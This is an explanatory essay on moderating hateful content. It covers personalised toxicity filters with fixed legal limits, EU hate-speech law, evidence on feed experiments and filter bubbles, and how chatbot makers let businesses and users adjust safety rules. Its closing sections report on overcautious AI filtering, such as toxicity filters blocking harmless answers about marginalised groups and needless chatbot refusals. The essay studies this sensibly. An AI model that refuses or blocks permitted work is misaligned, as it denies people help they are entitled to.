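Moscato and colleagues built the limit classifier by giving an OpenAI language model a written policy and asking for a yes or no with a confidence score. When the classifier classified a text as over the limit and the personalized model did not, the classifier's result overrode the personalized model's if the confidence was high enough. They measured user welfare by how well the final decisions matched each annotator's own labels for the survey comments.

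| Confidence required | Annotators with at least one changed decision | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 85 | 33.0% | 17.3% | 15.6% |

Average welfare changed by less than 1% at any threshold. On HateCheck, lowering the required confidence from 100 to 95 raised the average macro F1 by eight points, and lowering it further added little. The lenient annotators' filters improved by more than 30 points. The researchers acknowledge that this improvement was inevitable, because the limit classifier did very well on HateCheck and each override replaced a personalized decision with the classifier's. In this test, 95 looks like the best choice, since it gave most of the benefit and affected few people.

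The limit can only hide comments, so it helped an annotator when it hid one she had rated toxic but her personalized model had missed. A better model would also have hidden those comments. The annotators who ended up worse off lost comments they had rated "not at all toxic". At a required confidence of 85, the limit changed decisions for 42% of lenient annotators and 31% of the rest. The lenient group's average score fell only slightly, and the drop was not significant at the 5% level, although Moscato and colleagues describe the group as "heavily penalized".

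The share of people affected would be higher on a working platform, because a user may scroll past hundreds of posts in a day, whereas each annotator had only about 12 ratings in the test set. The sharp rise between 90 and 85 also shows how much depends on a number the language model generates about itself. Moscato and colleagues call these confidence scores well calibrated because they were lower for comments that divided the annotators, but calibration requires that, for example, about 90% of the texts given a confidence of 90 actually break the limit.

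### Clear hatred and illegal hatred

The researchers wanted their limit to represent the law, and they describe the European Union's Digital Services Act as defining illegal hate speech. The Act instead sets out what platforms must do about illegal content, while other EU law and the laws of member states determine which content is illegal.

One of those other laws, the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), requires member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or a member of such a group. They must also punish denial or gross trivialisation of genocide, including the Holocaust, when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. A state may punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb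 public order. According to the text, full harmonisation "is currently not possible", and by 2014 several countries had not fully carried the rules into national law, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal documents. The same post can therefore be a crime in one member state and lawful in another.

HateCheck fits this law poorly. Its hateful sentences target Black people, Muslims and immigrants, but also women, trans people, gay people and disabled people, whom the Framework Decision does not list. Immigrants are a doubtful case too, because general references to "foreigners" or "refugees" are too unspecific to count, according to *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020). Moscato and colleagues added sex, sexual orientation, age and disability to their written policy, citing a 2024 directive on violence against women and the broader laws of some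 member states. These additions may be sensible, but they go beyond the common EU minimum. Many of HateCheck's sentences also express contempt without urging anyone to do or feel anything, and the German case law that Zufall and colleagues drew on requires more than contempt for incitement.

A result from Moscato and colleagues suggests that HateCheck does little to test legal judgement. When they removed the legal text from the instructions and only named the Digital Services Act, the classifier still caught 99.6% of hateful sentences, and its macro F1 fell only from 0.936 to 0.927.

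Few offensive posts are illegal. Zufall and colleagues had annotators check German posts against the Framework Decision, and under 1% of 425 abusive or insulting tweets qualified as punishable. Even among 88 comments collected by an initiative against hate speech, only about 10% did. With no minimum confidence, the limit classifier flagged 29% of the survey ratings that counted as toxic, or nearly 14% of all ratings in the test. Some difference is expected because the survey included 4chan posts and the policy covered more groups, but a gap this large suggests that the classifier often flagged comments that were offensive but not illegal.

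*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) found the same problem with German incitement law. When several language models received ordinary instructions, only 34% to 49% of the posts they flagged were illegal. A platform that used these models to enforce a fixed limit would hide at least as many lawful posts from everyone as illegal ones.

Precision rose to between 80% and 86% when lawyers broke the offence into yes-or-no questions. The models answered each question separately, and fixed logic combined the answers. A post counted as incitement only if it incited hatred or called for violent or arbitrary measures, had a protected target, and was suited to disturbing the public peace. The models still caught 82% to 89% of illegal posts. Von Cossel works for the company behind the method, so an independent test would be useful. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*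 (2026), which concerns German defamation law, also found that specific legal information and worked examples improved a model's decisions.

HateCheck can't show how a limit would handle disputed posts, because Röttger and colleagues removed any sentence on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label. They also left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. A user is much more likely to contest a limit over a bitter joke about Muslims than over a threat to shoot them.

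### Tiers of limits

A platform may also want to forbid lawful material. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers of limits for language models that adapt to their users, in which no tier can permit what a higher one forbids. The law sets the outer limits, which rule out material such as incitement to genocide. Within them, each company sets its own limits according to its ethics, its community's norms or its commercial interests. One developer might let users create a model that tells "anti-woke" jokes, and another might forbid it. Users decide whatever remains, such as the tone and complexity of the answers.

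The same tiers would work on a forum, where a community standard could sit between the company's rules and each viewer's setting. They would also suit a chatbot that lets users adjust one threshold but not another.

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, says the model's developer must enforce the legal limits, and either the developer or a company building on the model can add others. The system should mostly refuse a request that breaks a legal limit, but it can respond to one that breaks a company's rule with a warning or an offer of support. A forum could similarly hide a call for violence from everyone and put a warning over a lawful but vicious insult. If viewers could remove the warning, it would be a default rather than a fixed limit.

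### What a limit could be based on

The tiers establish whose rule prevails, but a company still has to decide what its own rule covers. Beyond what the law requires, it could hide texts that readers rate as extremely toxic, texts that enough members of the targeted group object to, or texts that perform a listed act, such as threatening someone. These criteria give different results for posts that could harm a third-party target.

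| Post | Framework Decision | Severity | Targets' judgement | Type of act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invitation to gather outside Leila's shop | Covered only if it incites violence or hatred | Missed if the wording is calm | Probably hidden | Hidden as organised harassment |
| Leila's home address | Not covered, though other laws may apply | Missed, because it isn't rude | Hidden if raters know the context | Hidden as exposure of private facts |
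| A claim that Muslim pharmacists tamper with medicine | Covered if it incites hatred of Muslims | Depends on the wording | Probably hidden | Left up unless the list includes false accusations |
| A post calling ethnic Germans subhuman and saying they deserve to be wiped out | Covered, though states may add conditions | Hidden | Depends on whether a majority counts as a target | Hidden as a call for violence |

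The last row is based on a real post that von Cossel analyses. It calls for violence against Germans, a protected group, but he concludes that it isn't punishable in Germany. Germans are the majority there, so they don't face the realistic threat of exclusion needed for a post to count as disturbing the public peace. A platform that used German law as its only limit would have to show the post to anyone whose settings allowed it.

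Legislators and courts settle the law in public, but laws differ between countries, so a company must either show different posts in different countries or apply one country's law to everyone. The United States has no equivalent ban on hate speech, as Zufall and colleagues note, so an American platform that relied on domestic law would need another basis for most of its limit. Severity is easy to score, but the scores measure how readers react and can miss the most dangerous posts. Relying on targets' judgement gives weight to the people attacked, but it has the same weakness.

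Limits meant to prevent third-party harm seem best based on the type of act. Publishing an address or organising a crowd is dangerous whether or not readers find the words offensive, and a speaker can understand a rule against these acts before she posts. Someone still has to decide whether "see you all at the pharmacy" is an invitation to harass Leila, but that question is narrower than whether the sentence is toxic.

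### Whether the limit reopens the dispute

A critic of personal settings could object that the combined design solves nothing. People who disagreed about a single platform-wide standard will now disagree about the fixed limit, which is also platform-wide. The classifier can be biased against a dialect or mistake a rebuttal for an attack, and users have no setting to correct these errors.

If a limit that no user can lift affects only 1% of posts, people who disagree about the other 99% can each have the standard they want. Disagreement about the limit itself may be easier to resolve if the limit is defined by specific questions. In the study by Zufall and colleagues, two laypeople and a lawyer agreed fairly well on whether a post targeted a group and whether it incited hatred or violence. Agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.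 On whether the post was punishable overall, agreement was only 0.33 to 0.43. Prosecutors who judged invented posts agreed much more closely, so legal training seems to settle some of the questions on which laypeople disagree.

A platform may find it hard to keep its limit narrow. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey usually wanted unwelcome comments banned for everyone, so the platform will face constant requests to widen the limit. Moscato and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that a company could use their design to weaken enforcement by setting a minimal limit and treating everything else as the user's choice. To guard against both, a platform could publish the limit, report how many posts the limit hides, and add to it only after stating a harm to someone other than the viewer.

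### Other protections for people who are attacked

A platform can also limit a post's reach, which is a middle option between hiding it from everyone and leaving the choice to each viewer. The post stays up, but the platform stops recommending it, drops it from search results or caps how often people can forward it. Reddit's quarantines worked partly this way and sharply reduced the number of newcomers to the quarantined communities. Limiting reach suits the false claim about Muslim pharmacists, which harms Leila mainly by persuading customers who happen across it. It also protects people who never open a settings page, but it does little about the posting of Leila's address. The speaker may not notice that fewer people are seeing the post, so the platform should tell her, as it would if it had deleted the post.

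Leila may have no account on the forum, so she couldn't use a report button that only members can see. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires services that host content to let any person or organisation report material they consider illegal. A company could also accept complaints from non-users about breaches of its own rules. But Leila can't report a post she never learns of, and the members of a private group who chose to read attacks on Muslims are unlikely to tell her about it. The Framework Decision addresses a similar difficulty in criminal law by requiring that, at least in the most serious cases, prosecution not depend on a report by the victim. Platforms can rely on civil-society groups that monitor hatred. Röttger and colleagues interviewed staff at 16 organisations and found that many such groups already have "trusted flagger" status.

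A right to complain can also be used to suppress criticism, for instance if a restaurant owner reports every scathing review. The speaker should therefore be able to respond before a complaint is decided, and posts should be hidden immediately only when a delay could be dangerous, such as when they contain threats or someone's address.

A platform could also give the targeted group's judgement extra weight in the limit itself. For a text about group G, let s(G, x) be the share of raters in G who object and s(N, x) the share of other raters who do. A target-weighted limit hides the text from everyone if

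w × s(G, x) + (1 − w) × s(N, x) ≥ q,

where w is the weight given to the group and q is the cutoff. Suppose G makes up 20% of raters, w is 50% and q is 40%.

| Text | Objectors in G | Objectors among others | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded slur used as an attack | 100% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Reclaimed slur used among friends | 10% | 60% | 50% | 35% |

With the weighting, the limit hides the attack and leaves the friendly text up, instead of the reverse, so the group gains protection from abuse and more freedom to use its own language. The weighted share depends on identifying the group correctly and having enough raters from it, so, like the predictions of Fleisig and colleagues' system, it is better suited to choosing posts for human review.

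## Do personal toxicity settings create filter bubbles?

A narrow fixed limit leaves most posts to be filtered by each viewer's own setting. Critics worry that people who choose their own settings will each get a different and narrower view of public debate. They usually call this a filter bubble, a term people often confuse with two related ideas.

A filter bubble forms when filtering tailored to a person narrows what they see. Eli Pariser popularised the term in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which Gajewska and colleagues cite for the concern that software keeps showing people more of what they engaged with before. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an echo chamber as a space where people mainly encounter views they already hold. Selective exposure is people's tendency to seek out views they agree with.

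Suppose Ruth supports a new bypass and rarely reads anything by its opponents. If software hides their posts because she skipped similar ones, she is in a filter bubble. If she gets all her news from a group of fellow supporters, she is in an echo chamber, even if she sees every post in the group. If she sees posts from both sides but only opens the ones she agrees with, that is selective exposure. A toxicity slider that Ruth sets herself begins as selective exposure, but it creates a filter bubble if it also hides posts she would have wanted to read.

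The worry about toxicity settings combines four claims:

1. Strict users lose political disagreement along with abuse.
2. Tolerant users end up with a more hostile feed.
3. People lose shared knowledge of what others are saying, including about them.
4. A filter that learns from behaviour drifts towards what it already shows.

The main experiments on altered feeds bear on several of these claims, but none of them let people set a toxicity threshold.

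### Changing feeds during the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and researchers at Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half of them, chosen at random. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which replaced the personalised order with the newest posts first. A third experiment removed reshared posts. The table combines results from Nyhan and colleagues with the research team's summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*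 (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023).

| Change to the Facebook feed | Uncivil content | Political content | Hostility towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | From 3.15% to 2.81% of views | Slightly less | No measurable change |
| Newest posts first | Down 43% | Up 15.2% | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | Not stated | Down nearly 20% | No significant change |

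When the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content in people's feeds, content from opposing sources replaced only part of it. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw, while posts from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. The rest came from sources that leaned neither way.

Turning off personalised ranking didn't make the mix of political sources more balanced either. Iyer reports that when the feed showed the newest posts first, like-minded content fell to 48.1% and opposing content to 18.7%. With either feed, people saw about 39 posts from opposing sources for every 100 from like-minded ones, so the imbalance probably came much more from the friends, pages and groups people had chosen than from the ranking. Even so, few people were in an extreme echo chamber, as only 20.6% of US Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their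 content from like-minded sources.

These results weaken the fear that any change to a feed will alter people's politics, but they can't rule out slower effects. The changes lasted three months, and most participants had probably used Facebook for years. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a later experiment, with 4,965 users of X in 2023, in which the effects of an algorithmic feed persisted after people switched back to a chronological one. If early exposure has lasting effects, turning the algorithm off for a few months won't reveal them.

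The 2020 project appointed Michael Wagner to evaluate its independence. He called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues came closer to testing a toxicity setting, because they changed people's feeds according to what each post said. Their 2024 paper is *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

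The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. A language model identified the political posts in each person's feed and checked them for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group for seven days. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched participants' politics to the feeds of another group. Each experiment had a separate control group, whose feeds the extension did not change.

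| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while reading (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while reading (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates two points of warmth with three years of change in the US population. Two points out of 100 is a small change in one person's feelings, though that comparison makes it sound large. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 for the first group and −4.79 to −0.17 for the second. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly.

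This experiment may have affected attitudes when the earlier ones didn't partly because it changed more of the feed. Showing the newest posts first removed uncivil content equal to about 1.4% of a Facebook feed. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts equal to nearly 10% of an X feed, about seven times as much. The two teams also measured different kinds of content on different platforms, and the chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which could have offset any benefit.

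A toxicity dial would differ from this experiment in several ways. Participants didn't choose the change, and 74% noticed no effect on their experience. The posts were still there for anyone who scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed nothing, citing concerns about censorship. The language model also didn't flag abuse unrelated to politics, such as insults about someone's weight, and could classify a politely worded post as hostile. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hostile political posts affect the people who read them, at least for a week, but weaker evidence about what people would lose by filtering out rudeness.

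### Losing arguments along with abuse

A strict setting can hide political posts from both sides in equal proportion, or it can hide more from one side. Suppose Ruth's feed contains 40 posts that support a bypass and 20 that oppose it. If her filter hides a quarter of each, she sees 30 and 15, so a third of the posts still oppose it. If the filter hides 10% of the supporting posts and 40% of the opposing ones, she sees 36 and 12, and the opposing share falls to a quarter.

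The amount of politics in a feed could fall noticeably. Before the researchers changed their feeds, participants in the X experiment saw an average of 32% political posts, and the language model classified a third of those as hostile. Hiding every hostile post would have cut the political share to about 24%. Most people would probably lose less, because the researchers recruited during an election campaign and excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. For the median Facebook user in 2020, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed.

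Feeds can become less uncivil without becoming less political. When Facebook showed the newest posts first, uncivil content fell by 43% while political content rose by 15.2%. This suggests that many political posts were not uncivil, but it doesn't show that a toxicity classifier can distinguish an angry argument from abuse. "This council has lied to us for ten years and should resign" is a harsh accusation that voters may need to hear. A low threshold could hide it because it contains the word "lied", and a classifier trained without political context would probably score it like an insult between neighbours.

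Toxicity filtering doesn't necessarily hide more posts from the other side than from the user's own. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content in people's feeds, people also saw less incivility. If each kind of source stayed as uncivil as before, about 4% of like-minded content would have been uncivil, compared with about 2% of everything else. Opposing sources could still have been more uncivil than like-minded ones, because "everything else" includes politically neutral sources. But the result suggests that much of the hostility in a person's feed may come from their own side.

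A filter that learns from Ruth's reactions could skew her feed more than a slider would. With a slider, the same insult gets the same score whichever side it comes from, unless the classifier itself is biased. But if Ruth flags insults from opponents of the bypass and ignores equally nasty ones from its supporters, a personalised classifier can learn to hide only the opponents' insults. It would predict her wishes more accurately but give her a worse idea of how each side behaves.

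### Staying in mixed conversations

Defenders of personal settings can argue that filtering abuse exposes people to more disagreement. Suppose opponents of the bypass call Ruth a traitor whenever she posts in the town forum. Without a filter, she might leave and see none of their arguments. Even the lopsided filter in the example would still show her 12 of the 20 opposing posts. Whether a filter reduces the disagreement she sees depends on whether she would have stayed in the forum without it.

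The reranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues partly fits this argument. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry while reading and slightly warmer towards the other party, which might make them more willing to stay in a mixed conversation. But how often they visited X, how long they spent there and how much they replied did not change significantly. In the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who had toxic posts hidden from them spent slightly less time on the platforms.

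Neither experiment settles the question, because both measured use of a whole site. Someone can spend less time on Facebook and still stay in the one group where she meets her opponents. The benefit would also be greatest for people who attract abuse, and neither experiment recruited them specifically. A better test would offer a filter to randomly chosen members of politically mixed forums and count how many members with and without the offer were still reading and posting six months later.

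### What tolerant users see

A user who chooses a permissive setting sees more hostility than she would under a strict platform-wide standard. Her feed can be the same as it would be on a platform with no filters, because other users' filters hide posts only from those users.

Other people's filters can indirectly make a tolerant user's feed more hostile, because people don't reply to posts they can't see. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hostile post would normally attract ten replies that agree with it and ten that object. If eight of the objectors filter the post out, objections fall from half of the replies to a sixth, and the hostile view looks far more popular to tolerant users than it is. The effect should be strongest where the people who dislike hostile posts also used to challenge them.

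The closest evidence on how a harsher feed affects readers comes from the half of the X experiment in which the extension added hostile posts, an average of 11 a day. Participants became angrier while reading and about 2.5 points colder towards the other party. They hadn't asked for these posts, though, and people who choose a permissive setting may react less strongly. The posts also came from the participants' own side, so the result is most relevant to users with permissive settings who mostly read their political allies.

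Adding hostile posts may do more harm than removing them does good. A 23% increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. Nyhan and colleagues raise a similar possibility about like-minded content, which they reduced but, for ethical reasons, did not increase.

### Knowing what others are saying

Filters could leave people less informed about public events or about how others talk. The 2020 experiments offer some evidence on public events. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, removing reshared posts cut the share of political news in people's feeds by more than half, and participants then knew less about the news. Iyer reports this drop among the participants, so it is less certain that Facebook users in general would have lost as much knowledge. Showing the newest posts first did not significantly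 change political knowledge.

A toxicity filter would probably have a smaller effect on news knowledge, since people can learn about an election from a politely worded post. But a news quiz can't measure whether people know what others are saying about them. Leila, the Muslim pharmacist, could be well informed about national politics while her filter hides the rumour that is ruining her business.

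Other people's filters also create a problem for Leila. When she complains about abuse on the forum, a neighbour with a strict setting may truthfully reply that he has never seen any. If most of the town's moderate residents use such filters, the people best placed to support her will be the least likely to believe her. With one standard for everyone, either they would have seen the abuse too, or the forum would have removed it for her as well.

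### Filters that learn from what they show

The claim about drift applies only to software that adjusts itself, because a threshold that a user sets by hand doesn't change on its own. Such software could undo an attempt to broaden someone's feed. Nyhan and colleagues found that people who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see, and less likely to engage with any given opposing post. An algorithm that treated this as a preference would start showing them more like-minded posts again.

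A user can flag a post that a toxicity filter wrongly showed her, but she can't correct the filter about a post she never saw. Ordinary ranking software has the same problem to a lesser extent. In PRISM, a threshold rises only when she leaves a post well above it unflagged. But the filter hides posts above her threshold, so if it worked perfectly on a single dimension, she would never see a post that could raise the threshold.

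Suppose Ruth's threshold is 0.60 and, in a bad mood, she flags a mild post that scores 0.20. At a learning rate of 0.26, her threshold falls to 0.74 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.496. The filter now hides posts that score between 0.50 and 0.60, which she used to read without objecting. Her future flags can lower the threshold further, but nothing she does while reading can raise it.

In the full PRISM system, language models weigh ten dimensions together, so a post that exceeds a user's threshold on one dimension can still be shown. If the user doesn't object, PRISM treats the silence as tolerance and can raise that threshold. The filter can therefore become more permissive over time as well as stricter. The experiments by Gajewska and colleagues can't show how often either happens, because they used existing ratings, including ratings of posts that a working filter would have hidden.

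### Ways to limit the narrowing

The simplest remedy is to tell people what their filters have hidden. A notice in place of each hidden post shows where posts are missing from a conversation, but it also tempts people to click on things they wanted to avoid. A daily summary would be less tempting: "Your filter hid 42 posts. Nine were about the bypass, and three mentioned you." Ruth would not have to read the insults to learn that the argument was heated and that people were talking about her. The software would have to recognise topics and names, and it might miss a post about Leila that called her only "the pharmacist".

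Summaries help with lost knowledge, but users can't tell from them whether the filter was right. To help a user check, a service could occasionally ask her to review a random sample of her hidden posts. If 10% of the posts were hidden by mistake, a sample of 20 would contain at least one mistake 88% of the time. Her answers would also give a learning filter evidence it otherwise lacks, so its threshold could rise as well as fall. However, she would have to read some of the abuse she wanted to avoid. The service could reduce this exposure by sampling mostly from posts just above her threshold, which are the most likely to be mistakes, and by making the review optional.

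Separate controls for tone and topic would help users who choose strict settings keep seeing political disagreement. Gajewska and colleagues give the example of someone who is highly sensitive to violence but tolerates strong political rhetoric, and who therefore needs a stricter threshold for violence than for disrespect. A service could also identify political posts first and then judge how hostile they are, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but apply a more lenient threshold to them than to other posts. "This council has lied to us" would then get through, while an equally harsh remark about a neighbour's marriage might not.

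People can get around this remedy by presenting abuse as political comment. The software might classify sexist insults against a woman on the town council as political, so she would need a way to keep the stricter threshold for posts about her. The controls also have to stay separate, whereas one flag in PRISM can lower several thresholds at once.

None of these controls shows whether a filter favours one side. To find out, the platform would have to compare how many posts by a user's political allies and opponents it hides, which requires estimating the user's politics. Facebook made such estimates for its US users in the 2020 study, but many people who want fewer insults would not want the company to keep a record of their political views. The platform could instead run the comparison on volunteers and publish the results for each setting, so that Ruth could see, before choosing "strict",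 whether it tends to hide more posts from one side.

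## Chatbots that let users loosen the rules

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for fifty posts attacking a Muslim pharmacist, each in a different voice. Refusing silences nobody, because nobody has written the posts yet. The company's own product would write them, and the company has an ordinary interest in that output, much as a newspaper has in what it prints.

### Which arguments still apply

Part of the case for personal filters was that speakers keep more readers when each reader decides what to hide than when a platform removes a post for everyone. That argument mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot's refusal, though the refusal may still harm the user. A novelist who wants convincing dialogue for a bigot can write it herself, but a woman who needs an abusive letter translated can't do without the help. Refusals also matter more if a few companies supply most people's writing tools.

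The argument from the viewer's own tolerance is stronger in a private chat. Under Feinberg's test, an offence is less serious if the person knowingly risked it, and someone who asks for a crude joke has done more than risk it. The argument that people in a conversation need to see the same things applies only when the chatbot is answering in a group.

A user still can't consent for the person attacked, or for anyone who reads the text after the user copies it elsewhere. A refusal can help Leila in a way personal filters can't, by preventing the posts from existing.

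A refusal protects people more when the user would struggle to do the task without the chatbot. Anyone can type one insult about Leila, so refusing to write one barely protects her. Refusing to write fifty posts that seem to come from fifty neighbours, or to fake a realistic photograph, protects her more, because the posts would take most people hours and few people could make the photograph without software. But a determined user could still switch to another company's model or run an open one on their own computer.

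### Who can change which rules

Up to three parties set the rules for a chatbot's answers: the developer that trains the model, a business that builds a product with it, and the end user.

Google gives most of the adjustable control to businesses that build apps with its Gemini models. The Gemini API, which these businesses use to access the models, has a separate filter for each category of harmful content. Google suggests that a company writing video game dialogue might relax the one for dangerous content. The business sets each filter's threshold in its app's code, as Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains, so users can't change it unless the business adds a control. It could do this fairly easily by choosing "BLOCK_NONE" for a category. Google then blocks nothing in that category but still returns its ratings, which the app could compare with each user's own threshold.

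These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because, according to Google, the models are already safe enough for most uses. Google's *Safety setting*, an older copy of the guide, listed "Block some" as the default. A business that leaves the hate-speech filter off relies on the model's training to prevent hateful replies. Businesses cannot turn off the protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, or the filter for sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers.

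OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. The table follows the October 2025 version. Instructions in higher rows override those in lower ones.

| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, for every use | No contribution to catastrophic risks |
| System | OpenAI, for particular products or groups of users | Rules that depend on a user's age |
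| Developer | The business that builds the product | A shop's instruction to stay polite |
| User | The end user | A request for a rude poem |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing |

Under these rules, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing. OpenAI also has a rule against abuse, but if a user asks to be roasted, OpenAI wants the model to put that request first in most cases.

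The rules on hateful content are less flexible. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rule on hateful content about protected groups as a "platform" rule, which neither businesses nor users could override. This difference fits the limits of consent, since users can agree to be roasted themselves but can't agree to a joke about Muslims on other people's behalf. The commentary also lists the rule against abuse as a platform rule, so either OpenAI has since relaxed that rule or the list is wrong.

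OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude partly because it trusts that those with overly strict rules will lose out to competitors. Competition may protect users from needless refusals, but it doesn't protect Leila, who isn't a customer. A business whose chatbot too readily insults her may lose nothing unless the insults become a scandal. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, so its own limits could depend partly on what would embarrass it.

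On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, built around five values, including minimising harm and respecting people's ability to decide for themselves. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because it wants replies to suit each user's language, culture and preferences. It may also have removed its guideline on swearing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and called them similar in philosophy and practice.

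Anthropic publishes a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. The January 2026 version lets businesses adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits and lets users adjust it further within the business's limits. A user can ask for profanity or harsh feedback, for instance.

A company's models may not follow its published rules. OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, calls the remaining gaps significant.

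### One threshold users may pass and one they may not

Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, designed a way for users to override a toxicity filter when they run into it during a conversation. They were concerned that these filters block harmless answers about marginalised groups, such as a reply to "What is queer theory?", and make it harder for those groups to reclaim words that others use against them.

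Their design has two thresholds. The lower one marks brand risk, where a reply is legal but might embarrass the company. The upper one marks what the company won't show at all, for example because of legal liability. If H(x) is the toxicity score that Perspective gives a reply x, the software works as follows:

- if H(x) < 0.35, show the reply;
- if 0.35 ≤ H(x) < 0.7, let the user decide;
- if H(x) ≥ 0.7, replace the reply with a standard message.

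The software scores a reply by rating each of its two- and three-word phrases and taking the highest score. If that score falls in the middle band, the software shows the user which phrases caused the problem and the suspected type of toxicity, then lets her choose whether to see the reply. If she declines, it blocks those phrases for the rest of the session. If she accepts, it shows the reply and lets her choose whether to filter similar ones in future. She can allow the phrases, block them or decide later.

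The user's answer applies to every use of a phrase, so one click can fix a repeated mistake. But the same phrase can be friendly in one reply and hostile in another. Once the user has allowed it, the software judges the hostile reply only by its other words.

Chien and colleagues tested the design on 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind and analysed the results from 27 of them. Each volunteer talked with a chatbot about identity twice, once with a fixed threshold of 0.35 and once with the two thresholds, in random order.

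| | Fixed threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Times the filter was triggered per conversation | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Usability score (0–100) | 58.9 | 66.8 |

Participants chose to see the reply every time the software offered it. When asked about future replies, they allowed the phrases 68% of the time, blocked them 15% of the time and put off the decision the rest of the time. Usability improved by 7.9 points (95% confidence interval: 2.6 to 13.8).

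The pilot can't show whether people valued the choice or only the more lenient filter. Participants accepted every reply the software offered, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 would have shown them at least as much without any questions. Chien and colleagues set the lower threshold at 0.35 so that people would encounter the new feature often, but this also made the fixed filter unusually strict.

Participants also felt less able to change the chatbot's replies with two thresholds than with one, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Chien and colleagues suggest that users may have expected more control than the feature gave them, because they could unblock a reply but not edit it. The volunteers came from internal groups interested in responsible AI, and the researchers didn't ask about their backgrounds, so the pilot provides little evidence about the marginalised users the design is meant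 to help.

A more basic problem with the upper threshold is that a toxicity score doesn't measure legal risk. A reply that gives out Leila's home address could score below 0.35, so a company would need a separate classifier for its fixed limit, as in the design Moscato and colleagues tested.

### Fitting replies to one person's sensitivities

A chatbot could also write differently for each user, so that less of its output needs filtering. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., July 2026) compared seven ways to do this without retraining the model. It used the PRISM dataset (not the filter of the same name), in which people rated chatbots' replies from 0 to 100.

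For each prompt, the researchers took the reply the user had rated highest as the target. They used Perspective to score the target and their own system's reply in six categories, including insult, profanity and threat. The distance between the two replies is the average difference in score across the six categories. If the system's reply scores 0.30 higher for insult and the same in the other five categories, the distance is 0.30 / 6 = 0.05.

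The software also needs to know what the user dislikes. If she gave reply r a rating of ρ(r), and Perspective scored it τ(r) for insult, her sensitivity to insult is

s = the sum of d(r) × τ(r), divided by the sum of d(r), where d(r) = 1 − ρ(r)/100.

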